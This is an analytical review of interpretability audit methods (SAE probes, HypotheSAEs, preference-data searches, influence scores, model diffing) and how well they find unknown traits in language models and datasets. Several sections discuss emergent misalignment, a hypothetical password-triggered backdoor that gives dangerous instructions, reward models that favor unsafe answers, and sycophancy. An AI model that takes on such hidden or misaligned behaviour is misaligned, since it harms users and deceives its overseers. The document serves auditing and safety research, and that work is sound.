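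The comparison is not quite fair, because the LoRA score came from the original 500 concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier, and the researchers only tested tags for which they had found a good feature. Their result still supports the view that poor labels made SAEs look worse than they were. But their fix requires a list of named concepts and texts that people have already tagged, so an auditor can't use it to label a trait that nobody has thought of.

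### When dictionary probes did well

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for dictionary probes in detecting misuse of biology. They recorded each feature's highest value anywhere in a prompt, whereas many probes use only the last token.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes had beaten ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of datasets when both used the last token, and this rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use the whole prompt. The share fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could use the whole prompt too, by learning which tokens to attend to, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

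Gallifant and colleagues also reported success with SAE features on safety-related tasks, and their ordinary probes used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against explaining the disagreement between studies by this use of the last token, because the studies also differed in the features they selected and the classifiers they trained. They think the positive and negative results need not contradict each other.

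The most interesting exception is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. It couldn't train a detector on its customers' private data, so it used synthetic examples. The detector therefore had to work on data unlike its training data, a kind of task on which SAE probes had disappointed DeepMind.

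This time the SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than ordinary probes did, including those with learned attention, and their performance fell less from synthetic to real data. They also usually did better when trained on incorrect labels. The main exception was English-only data, where they didn't beat ordinary probes even on familiar examples. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

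Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger. The dictionary had eight features per activation dimension, compared with 32 in most earlier studies, and a smaller dictionary may split concepts less. The probes classified individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. The experiments don't show which of these reasons is right.

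Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in a good result, and outsiders can't repeat the main test without Rakuten's messages. But it also reports a less flattering result, which makes the rest more believable. A smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, found exactly the right stretch of text as often as the SAE probes did, and it did better when finding at least half of the stretch was enough. The study is good evidence that SAE probes sometimes beat other probes, but even here they weren't clearly the best method.

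### Flaws that nobody was looking for

The most useful evidence about discovery in these studies came almost by accident. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and one of these was a feature for question marks. When they checked the data, they found that only the harmless set contained questions and that all the harmful prompts were instructions. A probe could have scored well by treating questions as safe. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before running the experiment.

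This was a small-scale dictionary search. Nobody had named questions as a possible problem, and the researchers found it by ranking features and checking one of the top candidates in the text. The linear probe's AUROC wouldn't have revealed the flaw, since the flaw would have made it easier to score high on the training data. They write that if they had used only linear probes, they might never have noticed the problem without inspecting the data by hand. Their final comparison understates the value of the SAE because they trained the linear probe on data they had cleaned with the SAE's help.

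Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws. One of their tasks was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers looked at the last token of each text and found that the feature worked because the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

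The researchers made this discovery by looking at where the feature fired. Its label would not have led them to it, because a language model had described the feature as "statistical or numerical data and measurements". An auditor who read only that description might have concluded that ChatGPT likes statistics.

The researchers then asked whether they could have found the flaw without a dictionary. They ran their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and listed the tokens on which it gave the highest values, most of which were punctuation marks. This is the same method people use to interpret a dictionary feature, which is to collect the text on which it is most active.

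Their other example was CoLA, a well-known set of English sentences labeled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical text, but it also fired on some sentences labeled "grammatical". Many of these were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go", so their labels were wrong. The researchers reached the same conclusion with the ordinary probe by reading the "grammatical" sentences that it scored as most likely to be ungrammatical. The two methods didn't find quite the same errors, and only one sentence appears in both published lists of five.

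The feature may have had some advantage here. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than the ordinary probe did. But the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed ones. The vote is also an imperfect standard. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with only 13 percent of the labels. One of the five sentences listed as errors for the feature, "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", is unusual but correct English.

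### Why the flaws matter more than the scores

These cases weaken Peng and colleagues' premise that a linear probe can't supply candidate concepts. A probe does need labelled examples, but the labels don't have to name the concept the researcher finds. Here the labels were "human" and "AI", and the discovery was about full stops. An auditor could do the same with answers from an old and a new chat assistant, by training a probe to tell them apart and reading the passages it classifies most confidently. That requires no more prior knowledge than dictionary search does. So for discovery, a dictionary should be compared with a probe whose strongest examples somebody reads, and what those examples reveal matters much more than the probe's AUROC.

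The dictionary still has some advantages. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a probe combines everything useful for a task in a single direction, so its strongest examples may show only the most important pattern. A dictionary can list several patterns separately. If the AI texts also contained more apologies than the human ones, a feature for apologies might appear just below the one for punctuation, while the punctuation might hide the apologies in the probe's examples. A researcher could correct the punctuation, train a new probe and look again, but that only works if they recognize each pattern as it appears. Dictionaries are also convenient because public websites already have labels and examples for many of their features.

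The comparison was also not blind, because in both cases the researchers had already found the flaw with features when they looked for it with a probe. A list of punctuation marks is much easier to interpret if you know that the texts end differently. Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found their own flaw without an SAE, given more time, but they didn't try. Counting words and punctuation marks in the two sets of prompts would be even simpler, and should reveal the missing question marks immediately.

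Kantamneni and colleagues list other suspicious features that they did not follow up in this way. One scored about 0.99 on three tasks of sorting news articles by topic, apparently because it responded to the length of the text. Simple methods might have found that too. But only two examples support the claim that simple methods can match a dictionary at finding flaws, and neither shows how many flaws each method would find if two teams started without knowing the answer.

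### From prompts to model traits

DeepMind's researchers named harmful intent in advance, and it is a property of prompts, not an unknown trait of a model. The result is therefore evidence about the dictionary's quality, and it is relevant to discovery only to the extent that a poor dictionary makes a search fail.

How far that is depends on how large the difference is that the search must find. Suppose we only record whether a feature fires, and it fires in a share $p_1$ of one set of texts and a share $p_0$ of another. As a classifier that tells the two sets apart, it has

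$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_1 - p_0}{2}$$

In the invented example of the two chat assistants, the feature for words of admiration fired in 31 percent of the new answers and 12 percent of the old ones, an AUROC of about 0.60. That would be a very poor result in any of these experiments, but the feature still ranked first and led to a correct hypothesis. For a rare trait, a detector this poor might show almost no difference between the new and old answers.

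The flaws are closer to real discoveries, but they were in datasets. Smith and colleagues note that an SAE for a different model can do this kind of search. Finding the flaws therefore supports using a reader model more than it supports searching a target model's own activations.

The commenter who thought the model might have its own concept of harmful intent suggested testing whether features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it. This would come closer to testing for model traits, but refusal would still be a behavior named in advance.

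## Searching datasets and training data

Smith and colleagues found the missing question marks by accident, but HypotheSAEs is designed to find such patterns. It proposes concepts that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues tested it against several methods that don't use a dictionary. The company with two chat assistants could also use it to find concepts that predict whether an answer came from the new version.

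### How HypotheSAEs works

The dictionary is trained on embeddings instead of a chat model's activations. An embedding is one list of numbers, here 1,536 of them from an OpenAI model, that summarizes a whole text. The SAE only has to cover the concepts in one collection, so it can make do with about a thousand features and trains in minutes. A regression then picks the features that predict the outcome:

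$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\,\|y - Z\theta\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\theta\|_1$$

Here $y$ holds the outcomes of the $N$ texts, $Z$ holds the value of every feature on every text, and $\theta$ has one weight per feature. The software adjusts $\lambda$ until the L1 penalty leaves exactly 20 features with nonzero weights. GPT-4o reads ten texts where a feature is strongly active and ten where it is weakly active, then writes a label describing the difference. It does this three times, and the software keeps the label that best predicts the feature on other texts.

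The 20 labels are the hypotheses. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, marks which of the held-out texts fit each label. A hypothesis counts as significant if it helps predict the outcome in a regression that includes all 20, with a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05/20). Two hypotheses with the same meaning will therefore rarely both count as significant.

Movva and colleagues also prove a result about the step from feature to label. Let $S$ be the difference in average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

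$$S(\text{label}) \ \ge\ S(\text{feature}) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\text{label absent}],\ \Pr[\text{feature silent}])}$$

Precision is how often the feature fires when a text fits the label, and recall is how often a text fits the label when the feature fires. The denominator in the theorem is close to 1 for rare features. The theorem therefore implies that an accurate label for a predictive feature must also be predictive. But if precision and recall are both 0.84, the label can be less predictive than the feature by 0.16, and all but one of the significant hypotheses about headlines had differences of 0.16 or less. The theorem guarantees very little for effects of that size, so the evidence for the method has to come from the held-out tests.

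### HypotheSAEs and its rivals

Some of the tests had known answers. The researchers marked Wikipedia articles that belonged to any of the five most common categories, then checked whether each method could identify those categories. The hypotheses from HypotheSAEs matched the true categories with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.58. BERTopic, which clusters texts into topics, scored 0.48, and two methods that rely more on language models scored 0.15. On bills from the US Congress, BERTopic came within 0.02 of HypotheSAEs.

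The other tests used real outcomes. The headlines came from experiments on the website Upworthy, where readers randomly saw one of several headlines for the same article. The reviews came from Yelp, with star ratings as the outcome. The speeches came from the Congress of 2005 to 2007, with the speaker's party as the outcome. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and these are the numbers that were significant:

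| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam (a network trained to predict the outcome, with labelled units) | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC (prompting a language model with examples) | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes on the speeches, including training the SAE, while NLParam took 15 hours and HypoGeniC almost 10. NLParam and HypoGeniC have a language model check every hypothesis against every training text, so the researchers limited them to 20,000 speeches, whereas HypotheSAEs could use all 114,000.

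Part of this lead does not come from the SAE. The final version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* tests the same pipeline without one. When the regression picked 20 entries directly from the embeddings, 30 of the 60 hypotheses were significant, more than any rival method produced. Using the SAE raised the count to 45. Its features were also much easier to label accurately, with an average F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the plain entries. This comparison is good evidence that sparse features help a language model describe patterns, and it is a better test than the comparison with rival methods, which differ from the pipeline in many ways at once.

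Three researchers rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. By majority vote, 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs were helpful, 29 were interpretable, and 23 were both. BERTopic came second, with seven that were both. Most of that gap is because BERTopic had only 11 significant hypotheses to rate. Of those, 64 percent met both criteria, compared with 77 percent for HypotheSAEs.

Word counts provided another baseline for the speeches, using 300 short phrases that an earlier study had listed as marking Republican or Democratic speakers. Counts of these phrases predicted the party with an AUROC of 0.61, which rose to 0.74 with 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs. Of these hypotheses, 28 stayed significant after controlling for the phrases. The hypotheses were also clearer than the phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" was a sign of a Democrat, while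 HypotheSAEs proposed "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". A classifier that used every word might have narrowed the gap in prediction, but its features would have been just as hard to interpret.

### How strong was the prompting baseline?

Of these rival methods, HypoGeniC is the most similar to a black-box sweep. It shows a language model some labelled texts, asks for hypotheses, scores them, and asks for new ones based on the texts whose labels they predicted wrongly. The researchers gave it far more data than its developers had used, and allowed it up to 50 times the cost of HypotheSAEs. But they left it on its default model, GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-4o wrote the labels for HypotheSAEs. HypoGeniC therefore had the weaker model for proposing hypotheses, the step that needs the most insight.

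On the reviews, HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did, but with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. Several of the others say almost the same thing. The prompt didn't tell the model to look for 20 different and specific patterns, and doing so might have prevented this.

By 2026 standards this was a weak baseline. Movva and colleagues argued that a language model can process only a few examples at a time, but the 8,800 pairs of training headlines total perhaps 400,000 tokens, which now fit in a single prompt for some models. A model that reads them all may still not detect small differences in frequency. Jiang and colleagues found that language-model readers did worse than an SAE mainly when they had to compare many models at once.

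In a later comparison, the dictionary method HypotheSAEs did worse than ExperiGen, a system of two language-model agents. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*. One agent proposes a hypothesis, and the other decides how to measure it, writes code for a statistical test and reports the result. The first agent then revises the hypothesis or proposes a new one. The researchers report that ExperiGen found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, including HypotheSAEs, and that its predictions were 7 to 17 percentage points better on average across ten tasks. Data scientists who reviewed the hypotheses judged fewer than 5 percent to be false, compared with 20 to 25 percent for earlier methods.

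ExperiGen has one advantage in this comparison, because its agent keeps proposing and testing hypotheses and so gets many more attempts than a method that proposes 20 hypotheses once. Its significance threshold accounts for revisions within an attempt but not for the number of attempts. With a 5 percent threshold and 100 attempts, up to five hypotheses could pass by chance. If the reviewers' estimate is roughly right, that is too few to explain ExperiGen's lead. So the best evidence that a dictionary beats prompting at discovery in text comes from a comparison with a weak form of prompting, and a stronger form has since done better.

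### A confound that passed the test

Sengupta and colleagues also found a fault in one of the original hypotheses. Of the 15 significant hypotheses about speeches, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans were then in the majority, and the effect reversed in other sessions of Congress. The phrase was a habit of the majority party, which HypotheSAEs and BERTopic both mislabeled as a habit of Republicans.

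This matters for the argument that unreliable features do little harm because researchers can test each candidate directly. The hypothesis had passed a direct test on held-out speeches, but those speeches came from the same Congress. Testing on more of the same data rules out chance findings but not confounds. For example, if the company had collected the new assistant's answers with a stricter length limit, a feature for brief summaries would rank high and pass every test on new prompts run with the same limits.

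A follow-up, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), changes the regression to pick features that predict the outcome after accounting for other variables, such as which party has the majority. The researcher has to name those variables, so the method only removes confounds they have thought of.

### What preference data rewards

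Companies train models on datasets of human preferences, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. If people pick flattering answers, the model may learn to flatter, so searching these datasets can suggest traits to look for in the model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven datasets for preferences that they hadn't specified in advance.

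For each dataset, they trained a separate SAE on the differences between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. Each SAE had 32 features, with about four active per pair. A language model labelled the features, and another model checked the labels on 300 pairs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

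Some results were unsurprising, such as a preference for direct answers and structured formatting, but others were less expected. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and avoiding sexual descriptions lowered it by 14 points. Often the model had correctly refused a toxic request, and users chose the unsafe answer instead. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. This fits earlier evidence that training on this dataset makes models overconfident.

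In another dataset, Community Alignment, responses lost 34 points for mentioning environmental sustainability. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The label was accurate, but on its own it could suggest hostility to environmentalism, even though three quarters of the annotators described themselves as center or left-leaning. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

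To test whether the preference against refusals affects a model, the researchers trained a reward model on the LMArena data. A reward model predicts people's choices and can be used to train a chatbot. This one picked the safe answer in only 8.9 percent of safety tests, where guessing would score 25 percent. After the researchers reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2 percent, with no measurable loss on other tests. So the dictionary search had found a pattern in the data that changes what a model learns, though this experiment tested a reward model and not a chatbot.

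The most striking result apparently didn't require a dictionary. Other researchers had already shown that training on LMArena data makes models less safe. Zeng and colleagues prompted language models and clustered their outputs, without using a dictionary, and found that many of the votes conflict with safety.

Movva and colleagues also compared the dictionary directly with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to explain individual choices and then groups the explanations into principles. They took each method's ten strongest preferences from each of five datasets. Of the 50 preferences per method, 43 of the dictionary's were significant, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's, which did not include the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. A regression on both lists together is more useful, and in it 34 of the dictionary's preferences and 21 of Inverse Constitutional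 AI's were still significant.

That comes close to measuring counterfactual advantage, because a preference only counts if the other list doesn't already account for it. Both methods had such an advantage. The dictionary tended to find specific patterns, while the other method found broader principles, so an auditor with time for both would learn more than from either one. The result also varied by dataset, and the other method led eight to four on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. However, the same group developed the dictionary method and ran the comparison, and a stronger agent like ExperiGen has not been tested on preference data.

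A dictionary of 32 features also has room only for common patterns, unlike one with tens of thousands. The rarest preference the researchers listed appeared in 4 percent of pairs. If one pair in 1,000 rewarded a dangerous habit, a dictionary this small would probably have no feature for it.

### Searching training data without a dictionary

An auditor who already suspects a trait can have a language model flag the training examples that show it, or use embedding search, which retrieves the examples whose embeddings are closest to a description of the trait. Both methods find examples that resemble the trait, so they may miss examples that cause it without resembling it.

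*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a way to find training examples that strengthen a named trait, such as sycophancy. Given the trait's name and description, a language model writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The difference between the average activations under the two sets gives a direction. The method then scores each training answer by how much further it lies along this direction than the answer the model would have given by itself. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples from real chat datasets produced more of the trait than fine-tuning on random ones. This often remained true after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, scored high for sycophancy. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines directions of this kind with data attribution and reports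 higher accuracy.

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior. The usual formula is

$$\text{influence of example } m = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_m$$

where $\phi$ measures the behavior, $\ell_m$ is the model's loss on the example, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Roughly, an example has a high influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that also increases the behavior. $H$ is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

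Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used this to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterwards, about 45 percent of its answers to a varied set of 44 questions were misaligned, according to a language-model judge. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and trained the model again:

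| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to a safety classifier | about 47% |

The classifier, WildGuard, correctly labeled all the advice as harmful, but it was worse at identifying which examples would do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues think a better measure of harmfulness may exist. Influence scores from one model helped somewhat to filter another model's data, but they worked best on the model that produced them. An auditor who has the data without the weights would therefore lose part of the benefit.

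Computing the influence scores required a set of misaligned answers, so somebody had already asked the model the right questions and noticed the trait. Chen and colleagues likewise needed the name of a trait. These methods find causes, sometimes surprising ones, of traits that an auditor already knows or suspects.

### Traits the data doesn't show

A reader with no trait in mind can look through training data for anything odd, with or without a dictionary. This works for traits that are plainly visible in the data, including some that questioning the model would miss. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous instructions only to users who mention a certain password. A black-box sweep would almost certainly never include the password, but the training examples would. Searching the data can also catch a problem before anyone trains a model on that data.

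The difficulty is the amount of text. If 500 examples out of a million teach the habit, a language model that reads 2,000 at random will see one of them on average and has a 37 percent chance of seeing none. A dictionary can process all million cheaply. For the 200,000 Yelp reviews, Movva and colleagues estimated a cost of about a dollar for HypotheSAEs and more than 500 dollars for methods that have a language model check each review. So a dictionary may be most useful here for choosing what to read, provided that it has a feature for the habit and something makes that feature stand out.

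Emergent misalignment is harder to find this way because the trait isn't in the data. Somebody who read all 5,900 examples of career advice, or ran a dictionary over them, would correctly conclude that the model will give bad career advice. But the broader problem was revealed partly by questions about the model's persona and worldview, which none of the examples discuss. An auditor who knows about emergent misalignment might now guess that bad advice leads to something worse, but nobody could have inferred that from the data before the phenomenon was discovered.

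Paulo and colleagues describe other cases in which the data is a poor guide. Models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, but models trained on nearly the same code, with prompts that included an educational purpose for it, did not. Models trained on facts from a particular century later reasoned as if they lived in it, even on other subjects. In both cases, what the model learned depended on how it generalized, which an auditor has to examine the model to find out.

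The cause may also lie outside the fine-tuning data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to find features that misalignment training had strengthened, including ones for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for the sources of those features. The search returned stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the bad advice used in fine-tuning had strengthened characters the models had already learned in pretraining, which a search of the advice would not reveal. Retrieving these stories doesn't prove that they produced the features, and testing that would require training a model without them.

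## Finding differences between two models

When the training data doesn't show how a model will generalize, an auditor can compare it with another model, such as an earlier version, the same model before fine-tuning, or a competitor's product. Researchers call this model diffing, after the programs that list the lines in which two versions of a file differ. It suits the search for unknown traits because similar models behave mostly the same way, so the auditor only has to explain the differences. The auditor can compare the models' answers or their activations, with or without a dictionary in either case.

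### Comparing answers with a dictionary

The SAE method of Jiang and colleagues ranks a reader model's features by how much more often they fire in one model's answers than in the other's. To compare one model with several others, it takes each feature's frequency in that model's answers and subtracts the highest frequency among the others, so a feature ranks high only if it fires more often for that model than for any of the others.

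They first tested the SAE on known differences. They compared film descriptions of one genre with descriptions of other films, and ordinary chatbot answers with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in one of 13 tones. A language model then judged how well the top five features matched the true genre or tone, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related concept. The SAE scored 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. As a baseline, they gave both sets of texts to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference, which scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones. So on an easy task with one large difference, a single prompt did better on genres and about as well on tones.

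In the main experiments, which compared real models, Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 chat prompts to look for habits that set Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro apart from nine other leading models. They also compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a note saying it was being evaluated or deployed. They ran two baselines without a dictionary. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash described the differences between answers to the same prompt. One baseline then summarized the descriptions in batches, and the other clustered them. Each method could propose up to ten habits, and a language model checked every answer for each one.

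On average, the SAE's hypotheses had larger differences in frequency than either baseline's. In the comparisons with many models, more of the SAE's hypotheses were also confirmed, and together they applied to more of the target's answers. In the comparisons of two sets of answers, about as many were confirmed as for the baselines, and they covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the answers. The SAE used fewer tokens throughout. It used 3.5 million for the comparisons with many models, while the baselines used 25 to 28 million, because the SAE can process each answer once and reuse the result. For LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, it used 0.7 million, while the baselines used 1.3 and 1.7 million.

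Averages don't show whether the methods found different things, but Jiang and colleagues list every hypothesis that passed the check. These are some of them, with the number of percentage points by which the habit was more frequent in the named model than in the closest other model:

| Habit | SAE | Summarizing baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 invites further questions | +46.3 | +17.7 | +46.1 |
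| GPT-OSS-120B uses tables | +38.1 | +7.7 | +34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with a friendly remark such as "Of course!" | +50.9 | not listed | +13.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B produces corrupted characters | +35.4 | not listed | not listed |
| GPT-OSS-120B adds a section headed "TL;DR" or similar | not listed | +16.6 | +16.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B refuses curtly, often without a reason | not listed | +3.5 | +2.6 |

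The clustering baseline also found the habit that Jiang and colleagues present as one of their top results for Grok-4. When the SAE shows a larger difference between models for the same habit, the reason is often that its hypothesis is worded more narrowly. The summarizing baseline combined tables, numbered sections and headings in one hypothesis, and the difference shrank to 7.7 points because most chatbots use headings. Narrow wording is an advantage of the SAE, but an auditor would have noticed the tables with either method.

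The last three rows come closer to measuring counterfactual advantage, and both the SAE and the baselines have some. Only the SAE found the corrupted characters, which appeared in at least a third of GPT-OSS-120B's answers and which a language model may overlook. It missed the curt refusals that the baselines found, which were rarer but would probably interest a safety auditor more.

### Rare combinations

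Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a dictionary is better at finding rare patterns. They used a related method that looks for pairs of features that fire in the same texts more often than chance would predict. It scores each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ fires, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which features $i$ and $j$ both fire. The score is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only fire together. The method discards pairs whose labels have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", because they would score high but be uninformative.

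Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules in slang, among 990 ordinary texts. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model given all 1,000 texts and asked for up to ten surprising correlations found them only some of the time, and its answer depended on the order of the texts. This is good evidence that a dictionary can find rare patterns, present in one text in a hundred, that a single prompt can miss. The method takes work, because 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs and somebody has to read through the highest-ranked ones.

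They then applied the method to 10,000 of the examples used to train Tulu-3. Features for mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in the prompts occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests on new prompts showed that Tulu-3 had learned to produce this phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes on coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another model built on the same base, never produced it.

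The dictionary search found this trait without anyone naming it in advance, and the prompting baseline missed it. It is one of the clearer discoveries in this literature, although the trait is harmless. But the baseline was again a single prompt. Counting repeated phrases in the answers would probably have ranked "I hope it is correct" near the top, though it would not have shown which prompts trigger the phrase.

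### A direct comparison on the same answers

Kempf and colleagues compared the SAE method with a better sweep. Nanda is an author of both papers, so they aren't the work of rival groups. Kempf's team collected one answer from each of two models to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and gave the same answers to both methods.

In the sweep, Gemini 2.5 Flash described the differences between the answers. Software then replaced the models' names with a neutral placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" would land in the same cluster. Gemini summarized each cluster as a hypothesis, and the software restored the names to determine which model each hypothesis was about.

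Kempf and colleagues used the SAE pipeline from the example of the two chat assistants, with Gemini 2.5 Flash relabeling the top features and writing the hypotheses. They asked for 40 hypotheses, rather than the ten that Jiang and colleagues used, to match the sweep's output. They also had a language model rewrite the SAE's hypotheses in the sweep's style, so that phrasing alone would not affect the scores.

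A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the behavior appears, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the expected model.

Jiang and colleagues used a single score, the difference in how often the habit appears in each model's answers, which corresponds to the combined score in that example. An auditor who sorted hypotheses by this score would rank rare dangers low. In one of Kempf and colleagues' experiments, a hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 percent and a frequency of 3.4 percent, for a combined score of 0.03, while a hypothesis about shorter answers scored 0.73.

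Three other language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and for abstraction. On the abstraction scale, a hypothesis about a punctuation mark is a 1, and one about a model's general attitude to uncertainty is a 5. A highly abstract hypothesis can still be useless, such as "gives better answers".

### Three pairs of models

The first pair was Qwen 2.5 7B and a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which makes a model misaligned more broadly. The second was Google's Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume that the user is a woman. The third was a stable version and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for which nobody had a list of the true differences. These are some of the hypotheses:

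| Pair | Method | The second model ... | Accuracy | Frequency | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sweep | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 5.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | gives counterintuitive or harmful advice as a simple solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 5.0 |
| Qwen | Sweep | gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 4.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 3.33 |
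| Gemini | Sweep | uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| Gemini | SAE | uses more table syntax, such as pipes and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.33 |

Both methods found the harmful advice in the Qwen model, but the SAE's hypothesis about it applied to five times as many pairs because it was worded more broadly. Only the sweep found that the fine-tuned model made up facts and that its answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. The SAE produced more findings about finance, such as a preference for aggressive growth strategies.

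The SAE method missed a sevenfold change in length despite having 65,536 features, probably because it only records whether each feature fires somewhere in an answer. Nearly every feature has fewer chances to fire in a much shorter answer, so the change shows up as thousands of features firing in fewer answers, none of them labeled "short answers". The method did report shorter answers in the Gemma comparison, apparently through a feature that fires at the end of a message.

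Neither method found the Gemma model's assumption that the user is a woman. Instead, both reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The assumption did appear when Kempf and colleagues asked a question such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. When they sampled 200 answers from each model to each of those prompts, both models assumed a female user less than 7 percent of the time, with no significant difference. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. This case is therefore weak evidence about which method is better, because the trait was hardly present in the answers given to both methods.

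In the Gemini comparison, both methods found that the preview version used more tables. A simple text search confirmed this, with tables in 0.7 percent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 percent of the preview's. The SAE also found an increase in mathematical notation, which the sweep only hinted at. The text search confirmed that increase too, from 5.2 to 11.1 percent of answers. As the table above shows, the SAE's hypotheses were less abstract. "Pipes and hyphens," for example, is correct, but a reader has to work out that it means tables. Across all three pairs, the sweep's hypotheses had an average abstraction of about 4, and the SAE's ranged from 2.4 to 3.5.

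On the other measures, the methods were close. For the Gemini pair, the SAE's average accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 63 percent for the sweep, and for Qwen its hypotheses were rated slightly more interesting. The sweep usually proposed fewer hypotheses that failed on the answers they came from. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the sweep is competitive and that the methods complement each other, with the SAE better at details of wording and format and the sweep better at behavior.

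This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' results more closely than the papers' titles suggest. Their SAE did clearly better only when it compared one model with many, and Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs. An auditor comparing a new version with an old one would expect similar findings from either method, and could choose based on cost. An auditor tracking 20 models has a better reason to use a dictionary.

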